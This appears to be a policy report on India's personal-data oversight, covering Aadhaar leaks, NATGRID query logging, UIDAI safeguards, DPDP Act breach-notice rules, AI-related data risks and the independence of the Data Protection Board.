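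The person who wants the data does not have to be the one who approves the search. For phone tapping, the Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that a home secretary must approve each order and that a committee must review it. The home secretary and the committee members are still government officials, but the investigator has to convince someone else. Judges on call by phone could approve urgent NATGRID searches within an hour, and an officer facing an immediate threat to life could search first and apply for approval afterwards.

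### What internal logging checks

NATGRID logs every query, according to Vision IAS. If an officer looks up an ex-wife or sells a businessman's travel records to a rival, investigators can later use the log to find out who made the search. The log probably also deters some of these abuses, provided officers believe somebody reads it.

A log shows that an officer searched for a person at 10:42 and, if the system requires one, gave a case number, but a reviewer has to compare the entry with the case file to see whether the case had anything to do with that person. The log also does not record what the officer did with the results, such as photographing the screen. If a senior officer orders a subordinate to get a political opponent's records, the entry will look normal, and the people who review it may work for the same ministry.

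Reviewing 2 per cent of the 45,000 monthly requests would take about two full-time staff. That is 900 requests a month, or 300 hours of work if each takes 20 minutes to compare with its case file. If 1 per cent of all searches were improper, the sample would contain about nine of them, enough to show a problem and the units responsible. The reviewers would need to work outside the home ministry and have the power to open case files, and they should publish the results as totals.

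### Estonia's access log

Estonia lets people do some of this checking on their own records. Its public databases exchange data through a common system called X-Road, and residents can use the Data Tracker on the state portal to see which institutions have consulted their records, when and why. Patients can also see who has opened their health records. Someone who finds an entry they cannot explain can ask the institution about it and then complain to the Data Protection Inspectorate, which has penalised officials, including police officers, for looking people up without a work reason.

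People whose records are searched can spot things that an auditor would miss. For example, a woman might know that her former husband works at the police station that made a seemingly routine query about her. But not every database takes part, and the tracker leaves out searches that would reveal a criminal investigation, so it is better for catching nosy officials than for controlling intelligence agencies.

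India could adopt a version with a delay, in which NATGRID notifies each person six months after a search unless a judge agrees that a continuing investigation requires more time. At the current rate, NATGRID would send at least 540,000 notices a year, which the DigiLocker document wallet could easily deliver. Intelligence agencies would object that notices reveal their methods and targets. They would be right about a small number of searches, so judges would need the power to withhold some notices indefinitely. The nine men who resembled the bus station bomber would receive a message that police had looked at their records and were no longer investigating them. Some would find it alarming, but they would at least know whom to ask about the search.

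## Protecting the data and reporting breaches

Protecting data from thieves, careless web developers and clerks who sell passwords depends on how many copies exist and how well each holder secures its own. Rules on police searches do not prevent these breaches. In India, nearly all the known failures have happened outside UIDAI's central database, among the many organisations that connect to it or copy from it.

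### Where the data can leak

| Place | What it holds | How data usually gets out |
|---|---|---|
| UIDAI's central database | Fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and personal details | A hack, or an insider abusing access |
| Organisations that send requests to UIDAI, such as banks | Aadhaar numbers, request logs, copies of identity documents | A badly secured server, or storing fingerprints they should discard |
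| Departments that copy the number into their own files | Lists of pensioners, workers and ration card holders, often with bank details | A flawed website, or officials publishing the list |
| People with logins | Nothing themselves, but they can see whatever their account displays | Selling or lending the password |

The central database is probably the safest of the four. Enrolment agencies encrypt everything they collect, and only the central database can decrypt it, according to Privacy International's *ID systems analysed*. Nobody has produced public evidence of a break-in, and Fair Observer also attributes the risk to the outside systems that connect to the database. But outsiders cannot inspect the database, so this assessment depends largely on what UIDAI says about it.

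UIDAI has had to correct its design at least once. Its encryption of authentication requests needed a value that never repeated, but UIDAI built it from the day of the month and the time. The value therefore repeated every month, and whenever two people used a scanner in the same second. An attacker who could tamper with the traffic might have replaced the fingerprint in someone's request. After researchers reported the flaw, UIDAI confirmed it and gave each connection its own key.

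The organisations that connect to UIDAI are harder to supervise. In February 2017 UIDAI sent notices to three of them for illegally storing and misusing biometric data, according to The Leaflet's *Aadhaar: India's Honey Pot for Hackers*.

### The websites that published Aadhaar numbers

In the largest confirmed exposure, four government portals deliberately displayed people's Aadhaar numbers alongside their financial details, as Sinha and Kodali (2017) documented in *Information Security Practices of Aadhaar (or lack thereof)*. Two belonged to the Ministry of Rural Development, which runs pension and rural jobs schemes, and two to the state of Andhra Pradesh. The portals held an estimated 130 to 135 million Aadhaar numbers and about 100 million bank account numbers, according to the Centre for Internet and Society's *Aadhaar data of over 13 crore people exposed*. On the pensions site, anyone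 could reveal masked details by changing "nologin" to "login" in the web address.

The Centre, a research group, then withdrew the word "leak" in its *Clarification on Information Security Practices of the Aadhaar Report* (2017). It explained that the word was misleading because departments had deliberately published the data for transparency, without access controls, and stressed that nobody had breached UIDAI's central database. All the datasets were offline before the original report appeared, but search engines had already indexed much of the material.

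Later that year the government confirmed that about 210 official websites had displayed such lists. UIDAI responded in a statement, *Aadhaar data is never breached or leaked* (2017), that departments had published the lists under the Right to Information Act and that it had told them to remove the data. It said the numbers posed no real threat because nobody could misuse them without a fingerprint or iris scan.

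UIDAI was right about its own servers, but the rest of its defence was weak. As the central government had pointed out, the Right to Information Act exempts personal information unless a larger public interest justifies releasing it. A thief without a pensioner's fingerprint can still telephone her, read out her account number and the amount of her last payment, and ask for the code that has just arrived on her phone.

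The government did not disclose how long the data had been online or how many people it concerned, according to IAPP's *UIDAI confirms 210 government websites involved in data breach including Aadhaar information*. When an MP asked whether the government would set up an agency to compensate victims, the minister replied that the question did "not arise" (Rajya Sabha, 2017).

The removals did not last everywhere. *A Comprehensive Survey of Aadhar and Security Issues* (2020) lists a Jharkhand government system that exposed the Aadhaar numbers and personal details of thousands of workers in February 2019. It also lists a national housing scheme's site that had shown people's religion and caste. In a country with communal violence, publishing those details is more dangerous than publishing an identity number.

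### A login for 500 rupees

In January 2018 Rachna Khaira, a reporter for The Tribune, a newspaper in northern India, bought access to Aadhaar data from a stranger on WhatsApp. She paid 500 rupees (about 8 dollars) and had a working login within 20 minutes of making contact. She could then enter any Aadhaar number and see that person's name, address, photograph, phone number and email address. For another 300 rupees, the sellers installed software that printed Aadhaar cards.

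The login did not show fingerprints or iris scans. But the confirmation email described her as an "Enrolment Agency Administrator" for the government's network of village service centres, which suggests that the sellers controlled an account that could create others. According to Khaira, the sellers had targeted more than 300,000 village operators, many of whom had recently lost their enrolment work, and over 100,000 of them may have gained access. She did not explain the second figure, so it is best read as a guess.

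It is not known how many records, if any, were copied, but a buyer could have copied a great many without a list of Aadhaar numbers. The first of the 12 digits is never 0 or 1, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others, so there are 80 billion possible numbers. About 1.2 billion had been issued, so roughly one guess in 70 would have found a real person.

Global Voices' *India's biometric ID system is leaking personal data* (2018) reports that Bharat Bhushan Gupta, a village operator, noticed the problem before the newspaper did. He bought access, realised how much he could see and tried to tell UIDAI, but could not confirm that it was doing anything about it.

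UIDAI's regional officials told Khaira that this was a major national security breach. Its headquarters then denied any breach and said that someone had misused a search facility meant for handling complaints. That denial holds only if "breach" means breaking into the server. Misuse of an authorised account exposes people's addresses to strangers just as a break-in would, and encrypting the database does not prevent it.

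### Vaccination records and 815 million records for sale

In June 2023 a bot on the messaging app Telegram began returning personal details to anyone who typed in an Indian phone number. The details included a name, year of birth, vaccination centre and the number of the identity document used to book a Covid vaccine. They matched those held by CoWIN, the national vaccination platform, which had registered more than a billion people. Journalists tested the bot with politicians' numbers and published the results.

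The health ministry called the reports mischievous and baseless, and said CoWIN released data only after the user entered a one-time password. It also acknowledged giving some outside bodies direct connections to the platform, including one connection that reportedly needed only a phone number. The IT minister said the bot seemed to draw on previously stolen data and that nobody had directly breached CoWIN. Police later arrested a man in Bihar whose mother was a health worker. That would fit a misused login better than a hack, although the government did not publish a full account. The details were accurate, so data had been exposed, but the source and size of the exposure remain uncertain.

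Four months later a seller on a criminal forum offered 815 million Indian records, with Aadhaar and passport details, for 80,000 dollars. Resecurity, an American security company, found the advertisement, obtained samples and confirmed that some of the Aadhaar numbers were valid. Press reports linked the data to the Indian Council of Medical Research, which had collected Covid test results. Police arrested four people that December.

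The figure of 815 million came from the seller, but ComplianceHub.Wiki's *1.4 billion people, one database, expanding control* lists it as the number of records "exposed". Valid samples prove that the seller had some genuine data, but not how much. Even if the total was accurate, 815 million test records would cover far fewer people, because many of the more than 900 million Covid tests India had carried out were repeat tests.

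### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent cases involve contractors and supporting organisations. In September 2025 the security company UpGuard reported finding about 273,000 bank transfer documents, with account numbers and contact details, on an unprotected cloud server. The payments network said the data had not come from its own systems, and Nupay, a payments company, admitted a configuration error.

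The Reserve Bank of India introduced secure web addresses for banks to protect customers from fraud. In June 2026 a researcher using the name Srikanth L reported that the only registrar for these addresses had left more than 33 connections accessible without a password. The open connections exposed encrypted passwords, phone numbers and other login data for 5,576 bank employees, according to SC Media's *Indian bank domain registrar allegedly leaks sensitive data* (2026). The portal had reportedly run for 13 months without a proper audit, and the registrar has reportedly since fixed it.

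State Bank of India has confirmed a smaller exposure of 3,897 customer records, which it identified in suspected dark-web data, according to IBTimes UK's *Data Breach in India Exposes Customer Names, Addresses and Loan Records* (2026). An independent agency is investigating.

Two larger cases are still sellers' or attackers' claims:

- In July 2026 hackers allegedly leaked a terabyte of customer information, loan records and internal documents from several Bank of Baroda branches, as Business Today's *Bank of Baroda hit by cyberattack; 1TB of sensitive data allegedly leaked* (2026) described. A researcher attributed it to an extortion group called TripleX, according to Hindustan Times' *Bank of Baroda customers' Aadhaar, account details leaked?* (2026).
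- In October a group calling itself Scarlettgroup offered 70,000 identity records that it said came from the Rajasthan Police, including investigation files and customer identity checks. Business Today's *Rajasthan Police allegedly hacked, 70,000 identity records and 59,460 mobile numbers claimed* (2026) could not verify them.

Researchers have also found flaws that have not been linked to any known theft. Tamil Murasu's *உமாங் செயலி பாதுகாப்புக் குறைபாடு* (2026) reported weaknesses in UMANG, the government's app for public services, that put Aadhaar and provident-fund data at risk. The most serious flaw is in DIGIT, Indian-built software for government services that ten countries use. Antipov (2026), in *Госуслуги с брешью на 9,3 балла*, described it as an SQL injection flaw with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Attackers can interfere with DIGIT's databases without an account by putting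 database commands in an ordinary web request, which the server then runs. Programmers have known how to prevent this for more than two decades. Because the ten countries share the software, one repair can protect them all, but each remains exposed until it installs the repair.

An organisation can test a seller's claim to have its data by choosing which records to ask for, since a seller who chooses will pick the best samples. It should compare the answers with its own files and look for recent entries, because criminals often repackage old leaks. It can also prepare by planting a few invented people in each copy of a database, using different ones each time. If one of them turns up for sale, the organisation knows which copy leaked.

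### Virtual IDs, tokens, vaults and locks

UIDAI announced its main privacy reform, the virtual ID, on 10 January 2018, less than a week after Khaira's story. A virtual ID is a temporary 16-digit number that a person can generate and use instead of her Aadhaar number. UIDAI matches it to her, so the shop or company never sees the permanent number, and she can replace the virtual ID whenever she likes. But it protects only people who know about it and take the trouble to use it, and many of the poorest people depend on an operator for such tasks.

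Tokens protect better because they require no effort. When a phone company checks a customer, UIDAI returns a code unique to that customer and that company. If the same customer goes to an insurer, UIDAI returns a different code. Neither the companies nor thieves who steal both files can use the codes to link the files.

However, UIDAI lets organisations keep the full Aadhaar number where the law requires them to use it, as it does for welfare departments. Tokens therefore give the least protection to the ration and pension files that caused most concern in earlier court cases.

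Some departments try to achieve the same effect by hashing, which means running the number through a one-way formula and storing the result. Hashing with a standard formula and no secret key offers almost no protection, because there are only 80 billion possible numbers and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in 80 seconds. Developers often hash identity numbers to link rows in training data, so a ministry should ask who holds the key.

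Organisations that store full Aadhaar numbers must keep them in an Aadhaar data vault, a separate encrypted store whose key is guarded by special hardware. Their other databases use reference codes, so a thief who copies a pension database gets codes instead of Aadhaar numbers. A vault does not help when the thief logs in as a clerk, because the system will decrypt the number for him. It also protects only the number, and names, addresses and bank details stay in the ordinary database. In July 2022 an MP asked what the government had done about the state auditor's doubts over the vaults' encryption (Rajya Sabha's *Security Concerns Regarding Aadhaar Encryption* (2022)).

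The same MP asked why UIDAI had advised people not to hand out photocopies of their Aadhaar cards and then withdrawn the advice. The advice was sound, since hotels and landlords collect photocopies that no vault protects. Withdrawing it gave people the impression that photocopies were safe.

A biometric lock lets a person block all fingerprint, iris and face checks on her Aadhaar number until she unlocks it. This stops a criminal who has copied her fingerprint from using it. The lock is less practical for people who need a fingerprint to collect rice every month, and UIDAI leaves biometrics unlocked by default. Locking only fingerprint withdrawals from bank accounts by default, and leaving ration checks alone, would protect more people with less trouble.

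### Why a leaked fingerprint is different

A stolen fingerprint, unlike a stolen password, cannot be replaced. People also leave fingerprints on whatever they touch, as Elektor points out, so a criminal may not need to break into a database to get them. In 2018 police in Telangana arrested a man who had copied fingerprints from land documents on a government website, made rubber stamps of them and used them to activate thousands of SIM cards. The case undermined UIDAI's 2017 argument that a published Aadhaar number was harmless without a fingerprint, because another department had published the fingerprints.

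UIDAI has made such fraud harder. Approved scanners sign each capture, which stops someone from replaying a stored image, and software tries to detect a fake finger. Engineers can also protect people against database leaks by storing a scrambled version of a fingerprint, which they can replace with a differently scrambled version if it leaks. But this cannot stop someone from using a good silicone copy of the finger.

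In *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*, Banerjee (2026) traces the problem to India's choice between 2009 and 2016 to adopt a single permanent biometric identifier for banking, telecoms, tax and welfare. One stolen fingerprint can therefore help a thief attack several services at once.

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, including the fingerprints of 5.6 million. The government wrote to the victims and paid for identity protection, which Congress extended through the 2026 budget year. That was far more than any victim of an Indian government leak has received. But the protection was temporary, and the victims will still have the same fingerprints when it ends.

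### Who can complain

Under Section 47 of the original Aadhaar Act, a court could hear a case about an offence under the Act only if UIDAI or someone it authorised had complained. A person whose data an official had sold could not start a prosecution under the Act. If a prosecution might embarrass UIDAI, it could decide not to complain.

UIDAI did use the criminal law after the Tribune story. On 5 January 2018, a day after publication, the authorities filed a criminal complaint against the newspaper and Khaira, according to CPJ's *Police file complaint against journalist and newspaper following data breach exposé* (2018). HuffPost India's *FIR registered against The Tribune and its reporter for Aadhaar data breach* (2018) reported that the alleged offences included cheating by impersonation, forgery and breaches of the Aadhaar Act. The complaint also named three of the people who had sold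 her access. UIDAI said it respected press freedom and was not "shooting the messenger", according to The Quint's *FIR against Tribune and reporter for Aadhaar data breach story*. Khaira had used a false name and an unauthorised login, so UIDAI had a legal argument. But she took no money and did not publish anyone's data, and without her purchase UIDAI would probably have continued to miss the illegal sales.

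In 2018 the Supreme Court majority said that Section 47 needed an amendment to let victims complain, although IndiaSpend reported that the Court had struck the section down. Parliament amended it in 2019, so individuals can now complain about offences such as impersonation and unauthorised disclosure. UIDAI is still the only body that can complain about unauthorised access to the central database. The amendment also introduced civil penalties of up to 10 million rupees for organisations that break the rules, but an inquiry also requires a complaint from UIDAI.

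People who find security flaws have had little encouragement to report them privately. In February 2018 the French security researcher Baptiste Robert publicly warned of an SQL injection flaw in Telangana's postal portal that exposed benefits, deposits and loans linked to Aadhaar numbers. He had contacted the government weeks earlier and received no reply, according to The Diplomat's *Aadhaar: India's Flawed Biometric Database*.

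The same argument came up again in August 2026. CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, asked Nisarga Adhikary, a 19-year-old researcher, not to publicise vulnerabilities while officials were fixing them. Adhikary refused and accused the agency of incompetence, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In asks teen researcher to hold off public vulnerability disclosures* (2026). Days later Adhikary emailed CERT-In from an official government account, demonstrating another apparent lapse (Hindustan Times' *Told to stop posting flaws, teen hacker uses govt email ID* (2026)).

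CERT-In's request was reasonable because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps criminals, but it would be more persuasive with a deadline. Many security teams give an organisation 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. India could combine such a rule with legal protection for researchers who test in good faith and take no more data than they need to prove the problem.

### The breach notice that begins in May 2027

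Since 2022, organisations have had to report cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours, but they have had no general duty to tell the people affected. That duty begins with the DPDP Act's other main duties in May 2027. An organisation must then tell each affected person without delay:

- what happened, when, and how much data it involved;
- what the likely consequences are for her;
- what the organisation is doing about it and what she can do to protect herself; and
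- whom she can contact.

An organisation that has a data breach must inform the Data Protection Board, as well as the people affected, without delay, then send the Board a detailed report within 72 hours. Breaches of any size count, including an email sent to the wrong customer. This favours the people affected in principle, but they may stop reading the notices if every trivial mistake produces one.

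The maximum penalty is 2.5 billion rupees for failing to take reasonable security measures and 2 billion for failing to give notice. For a breach of 815 million records, the higher figure is about 3 rupees a record. The total would still worry most companies, but a ministry would pay it into the government's own main account, and victims would receive none of it. The Act also repeals the older provision that let people claim compensation from companies that were careless with their data. After May 2027, victims will be more likely to learn about a breach but less able to get money for it.

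Some people still won't receive a notice. If the Rajasthan files are genuine and a similar leak happened after May 2027, the police would not have to notify the people named in investigation records, because the crime exemption removes that duty, but they would probably have to notify their own staff about leaked pay slips. A department that deliberately posted a list of pensioners could also deny that a breach had occurred, since its own officials had approved the posting.

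### What AI adds

An AI project creates extra copies of personal data. To train a model on ration records, a department will typically extract them from the main database, clean them, send some to a contractor for labelling, store several versions for testing and back everything up. If ten copies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one leaks is almost 10 per cent. Project copies are also likely to be less secure than the original, because engineers make them in a hurry and no one is responsible for them after the project ends. The trained model may be another copy, since some models reproduce parts of their training data.

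AI companies have also made this kind of mistake. In 2023 the security firm Wiz revealed that Microsoft researchers sharing a set of training images had published a link that opened 38 terabytes of private files, including backups of two employees' computers. In January 2025 Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the internet with more than a million log entries, some containing users' conversations. A state food department should assume that it will make such mistakes too, since they happen even at companies with many skilled engineers.

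The remedy is mostly routine data management. A department should keep a list of every copy of the data, with a named owner and deletion date for each. It should also remove Aadhaar numbers, phone numbers and bank details before training, since a model that predicts grain demand, for example, doesn't need them. Training inside a clean room, which the records never leave, avoids most of the copying.

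AI also makes stolen documents easier to exploit. If the alleged Bank of Baroda leak consists of scanned pages of 200 kilobytes each, a terabyte would hold about 5 million pages. One person reading a page a minute would need around 42 working years to read them all. Software can extract the names, incomes and phone numbers in a few days, then write each customer a convincing message about their loan.

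Leaked face and voice samples can also be used for impersonation. In 2024 Sunil Mittal, chairman of the group that owns the phone company Airtel, said that fraudsters had cloned his voice and called one of his executives in Dubai to request a large transfer. The executive was suspicious and refused. That year an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about 25 million dollars after a video call in which the other participants were fakes. In April 2025 people began posting fake Aadhaar cards made with ChatGPT. A genuine card carries a signed code that a forger cannot reproduce, but this stops the fraud only if whoever accepts the card scans the code.

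ASHA, India's planned assistant for ration complaints, will create more such recordings because it will take some complaints by telephone. The food department could transcribe each call, delete the recording once the complaint is settled, and never use a caller's voice as proof of identity.

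## Setting up independent oversight

A food department can promise to delete its recordings of people's complaints, but a caller has no way to check that it did. Someone outside the department has to check for her. An overseer, whether an auditor, a regulator or a court, needs four things:

- **Documents:** the power to demand records, including access logs and test results that the department would prefer to keep private.
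- **Independence:** members whom the department does not choose, pay or discipline.
- **Speed:** decisions that arrive before people lose something, and before the department deletes its logs.
- **Binding orders:** the power to make the department stop, and not just advise it to.

India has four official bodies that could oversee how departments use personal data, and each falls short somewhere.

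| Overseer | Documents | Independence | Speed | Binding orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State auditor | Can demand papers from any office it audits | Strong | Years | No |
| Information Commission | Can inspect records when deciding an appeal | Moderate, since ministers have a majority on the committee that picks its members | About a year in a recent case | Yes |
| Data Protection Board | Has a civil court's powers once it has a case | Weak | Six months or more, once it has members | Yes |
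| Courts | Can order anyone to produce them | Strongest | Days for an interim order, years for a ruling | Yes |

### The audit of UIDAI

The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) audits the central and state governments. Under the constitution, Parliament can remove the CAG only by the procedure for removing a Supreme Court judge, and the CAG may not take another government post after leaving office. In April 2022 the government presented to Parliament the CAG's report on UIDAI, the first performance audit of the authority, according to The Wire. A performance audit examines how well an organisation does its job as well as how it spends its money.

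The auditors examined the five years to March 2019, and several of their findings bear directly on the people who depend on Aadhaar:

- By November 2019 UIDAI had cancelled more than 475,000 numbers because they were duplicates. That is roughly one in 2,600, a low rate, but it counts only the duplicates UIDAI had found.
- UIDAI had also issued numbers with the same biometric data to different people. This is worse for the people concerned than a spare number, because one of them may fail every fingerprint check.
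- People updated their biometrics 30.4 million times in the year to March 2019. More than 73 per cent of these updates, over 22 million, were voluntary corrections of faulty biometrics, for which people paid a fee.
- UIDAI had no system for analysing why authentications failed.
- UIDAI did not check the equipment and technical support of organisations before connecting them, and could not confirm that they followed its regulations afterwards.

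The CAG concluded from the paid updates that UIDAI had originally captured poor biometrics. That is probably part of the explanation, although manual work also wears down fingerprints and children's fingers grow. In either case, residents had to pay for the updates even though they had not caused the problem.

The finding on failed authentications undermines evidence UIDAI gave the Supreme Court. In 2018 the majority relied on UIDAI's claim of 99.76 per cent accuracy when it upheld the Aadhaar Act. Three and a half years after the ruling, the auditors showed that UIDAI had not been studying its failures at the time, so it could not have told the judges whether the failures fell mainly on labourers, elderly people or customers of shops with bad scanners.

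Most of the known leaks occurred at organisations connected to UIDAI. UIDAI had only 349 staff at the end of March 2021, which helps to explain why it supervised these partners so loosely.

#### What followed

The auditors recommended that UIDAI audit every connected organisation at least once every three years, consider suspending those that skip their annual audit, analyse failed authentications, and review the fee for voluntary biometric updates. UIDAI agreed to the recommendations at a meeting on 14 October 2020. The lower house received the report on 5 April 2022, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Audit Report on 'Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India' Presented* (2022), so the public could not read what UIDAI had agreed to until about 18 months after the meeting.

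UIDAI moved in the other direction on the fee for most people, raising the charge for a biometric update from 100 to 125 rupees in October 2025. It also waived the charge for one year for children aged 7 to 15. The CAG could not prevent the increase because it can only make recommendations. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which questions departments about the CAG's reports, has the same limit, and it did not call in UIDAI until July 2025.

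The CAG would be more useful for overseeing AI if it audited earlier, because an audit published three years after the period it covers comes too late to prevent families from going without rations. It can start an audit without a complaint, its auditors can demand test results, and the ministry under audit can't dismiss its head. It could therefore visit 1,000 households that NIRMAL, the planned AI-driven registry of ration beneficiaries, had marked for removal during a pilot, and publish the error rate before the food department cancelled any cards.

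### The right to information

Citizens can also demand records. Under the Right to Information Act, 2005, a public body has 30 days to answer a request. Dissatisfied applicants can appeal to a senior official in the same body, and then to an Information Commission, which can order the release of records and fine officials up to 25,000 rupees. The prime minister, another minister and the leader of the opposition choose the central commissioners.

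#### The clause that changed

Section 8(1)(j) of the Act covers personal information. Until November 2025, it let an official refuse a request if the information had no relationship to any public activity or interest, or if releasing it would be an unwarranted invasion of someone's privacy, but the official still had to release it if the larger public interest justified doing so. It also barred officials from denying a citizen any information they could not deny to Parliament or a state legislature.

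Section 44(3) of the DPDP Act replaced all this with "information which relates to personal information" (India Code, 2023).

Suppose a food department cancels 400 ration cards in one district after a software match, and a reporter asks for the households' names and the reason recorded for each. Under the old clause, the official would have had to weigh the request. Cancelling a public benefit is clearly a public activity, so the department might well have released the names and reasons, with phone and bank account numbers blacked out. Under the new clause, the official can refuse the request because the list contains names.

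The government points out that another provision, Section 8(2), still lets a public body release exempt information when the public interest outweighs the harm, and a conscientious official will use it. But under Section 8(2) a body "may" release the information, and a department that has made an embarrassing mistake has little reason to use that discretion in the reporter's favour. The old clause made weighing the public interest part of the exemption itself, so an official who skipped that step had applied the exemption wrongly.

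The government is right to worry about privacy, since many official websites had published people's Aadhaar numbers. But the old clause already allowed officials to withhold those numbers. The departments failed to apply the test, and abolishing it will not make them more careful.

#### Why ration groups and reporters object

The campaign for the Right to Information Act began partly in villages in Rajasthan in the 1990s, where a workers' group read official wage records aloud at public meetings. Villagers would point out that a man on the list had died or had never worked on the project. They needed the workers' names to check the records this way. The National Campaign for People's Right to Information, which grew out of that movement, is among the organisations now challenging the amendment. In August 2026 the lawyer Prashant Bhushan told the Supreme Court that officials could use the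 new wording to withhold details of ration cards and welfare schemes, and even charge sheets pending against public officials, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to DPDP Act*.

Reporters complain that they lose a way of getting documents, and that from May 2027 the DPDP Act's duties will apply to the personal data in their own files, because the Act has no exemption for journalism. According to Supreme Court Observer, the lawyer Nisha Bhambhani argued that reporters would need consent from the people they investigate and would have to erase information if those people asked. A minister's secretary who had sold ration licences, for example, would be unlikely to consent. Telangana Today reported the petitioners' argument that journalists and activists often need limited personal information to expose corruption and conflicts of interest.

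These objections matter for oversight because reporters exposed several failures that official bodies had missed, including the 500-rupee login to Aadhaar data and the untested software that flagged voters. Scroll's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* reports that the amendment took effect with the Rules in November 2025. The restriction on public access therefore began 18 months before the Act's main protections for people's data.

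### One citizen's request to UIDAI

On 28 August 2025 a person named Janani asked UIDAI who had looked at the records linked to her or his Aadhaar number. The Central Information Commission's *Janani vs Unique Identification Authority of India* (2026) sets out the four questions:

1. Had any public authority, connected organisation or UIDAI official asked for Janani's Aadhaar-linked financial data, biometric metadata or device identifiers?
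2. Had UIDAI shared metadata or "behavioral analytics" about Janani's use of Aadhaar beyond normal authentication?
3. Did access logs exist that showed queries about Janani's number by UIDAI staff or outsiders?
4. What internal audits or reviews had covered the number, and which officials had carried them out?

UIDAI replied within the 30-day limit. It sent links to the Aadhaar Act and its regulations, and said the request was a hypothetical question that called for analysis, which the Right to Information Act does not require. Janani appealed the same day. In October 2025 a senior UIDAI official rejected the appeal, saying that a yes-or-no answer would mean searching a database of "over 20 billion entries". The official added that UIDAI could share information only under Section 33 of the Aadhaar Act, and that people could see their own authentication history on UIDAI's website or app.

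The Commission heard the case on 26 October 2026. Janani did not attend. UIDAI's representatives now said the information was not available in their official records. The commissioner, P. R. Ramesh, held that the law gives access to existing records and does not oblige an authority to collate data it does not keep in the form requested. He disposed of the appeal the same day, and UIDAI disclosed nothing.

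UIDAI's objection to the wording was reasonable, because the Act gives people copies of records and Janani asked mainly whether certain things had happened. A better request would have asked for a copy of every log entry from 1 March to 28 August 2025 showing which organisation or UIDAI user had opened the record under that number.

UIDAI's other reasons are weaker. The size of the database is hardly an obstacle, because UIDAI's own app finds one person's authentication history among the same billions of entries. UIDAI also changed its explanation, first saying that the records would take too much work to search and later that it did not have them. If UIDAI logs which of its officials open a person's file, it could have searched the log for one number. If it keeps no such log, it has a serious security problem that affects more than a billion people. The Commission can inspect documents and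 take evidence on oath in an appeal, but nothing in the order shows that the commissioner asked which explanation was correct.

The delay probably mattered as well. UIDAI normally deletes authentication records after six months, so by the time of the hearing it should have deleted everything that existed when Janani first asked, unless it treated the appeal as a pending dispute. On the day it registers an appeal, an Information Commission could order the body concerned to preserve the relevant logs.

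The amended personal information clause played no part in the decision. But read literally, its six words would also let an official refuse people's requests for their own records, because those records relate to personal information.

From May 2027 the DPDP Act will also let a person ask an organisation which other organisations it has shared her data with. This would answer much of Janani's second question, but the right applies only to organisations she has given consent to. It also excludes data that an organisation supplied, on a written request, to a body investigating offences, so a woman could learn that her bank had sent her details to an insurer but not that it had sent them to the police.

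### The Data Protection Board

The Data Protection Board will enforce the DPDP Act. The government established it on 13 November 2025 and set its membership at a chairperson and four others, according to DPDP Wiki. A month and a half later, the IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said that developers had built the software for the Board's online office, but the government was still working out how to appoint members (*Indian Broadcasting World's Data Protection Board appointment modalities being readied*, 2025). The Board still had no members a year after its creation, and news outlets had reported no appointment by early December 2026.

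The vacancy already affects people with disputes. *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) describes a growing body of court decisions that refer litigants to the Board. The judges may believe that a specialist regulator will deal with these complaints, but nobody there can take them up.

#### What the Board will be able to do

On paper the Board has considerable powers. It can summon witnesses, inspect documents and data, issue interim orders during an inquiry and give binding directions. It can also impose penalties, but only if it finds a breach "significant", a word the Act does not define.

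The Data Protection Board's largest weakness is that it cannot start an inquiry by itself. Under Section 27 it needs a breach report, a complaint, a reference from the central or a state government, or a direction from a court. That is adequate when a customer knows her bank has misused her data, but poorly suited to software that compares millions of records in the background, because most of the people affected won't know they have something to complain about.

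A contested complaint could also take about 17 months, even if everyone keeps to the basic time limits. A person must first use the organisation's own grievance process, which can last up to 90 days. The Board then has six months to finish its inquiry and can extend this by up to three months at a time, any number of times. The losing side has 60 days to appeal to the telecom tribunal, which should try to decide within another six months.

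The Board may struggle to keep to those limits. If one in 10,000 of India's roughly one billion adults complained in a year, the Board would receive 100,000 complaints, and its five people would each have to decide about 80 per working day. Staff and software could sort the complaints, and mediation could settle some of them, but an inquiry into an AI system takes weeks of a specialist's time.

#### Who chooses the members

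The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) set up one committee to select the chairperson and another to select the other members. The Cabinet Secretary, India's most senior civil servant, heads the first, which also includes the top officials for law and information technology and two experts whom the government picks. The IT ministry's top official heads the second, which also includes the top law official and two government-picked experts. The government then makes the appointments.

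The IT ministry has been responsible for UIDAI since 2015. Its most senior official will therefore lead the selection of four of the five people who hear complaints against UIDAI.

In 2018, a government committee led by the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna produced an earlier draft of the privacy law that would have put the Chief Justice of India or another Supreme Court judge in charge of selecting the regulator's members. Ministers removed the judge's role in selection from the next version.

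#### Who employs them

Board members serve for two years, and the government can reappoint them. Surya (2023) warned in *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023*, an analysis for PRS Legislative Research, that short terms with the possibility of reappointment could affect the Board's independence. For example, if members start in January 2027, the main duties begin that May, and the Board would decide the earliest contested complaints in about February 2028. The members would then have less than a year left, and would depend on the government for another term while deciding their first cases against its departments.

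The Rules also place members under the civil service's disciplinary code, which covers suspension and penalties. The central government approves the chairperson's leave and makes the final decision on any term of employment that the Rules do not cover.

The Board needs the government's approval to appoint staff. They will come on loan for up to five years from ministries, state governments, public companies or the National Institute for Smart Government, which supplies staff for government technology projects. If a case involved a food department, an investigator on loan from that department would have to examine colleagues she expected to rejoin. The institute also supplied staff for UIDAI's work with the states. The CAG found that the Cabinet committee had approved that arrangement for one year and that UIDAI had continued it for years. The Board should at least bar borrowed staff from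 cases that involve a previous employer.

#### The case for the design

The ministry's May 2026 advertisement for members called the Board an "independent adjudicatory authority", according to DPDP Wiki, and the Act requires the Board to function as an independent body. The law partly supports that description. The government may not cut members' pay after appointing them, and it must hear members before removing them. For a year after leaving, members need the government's permission to take another job. At least one member must be a legal expert, and anyone can appeal against the Board's orders.

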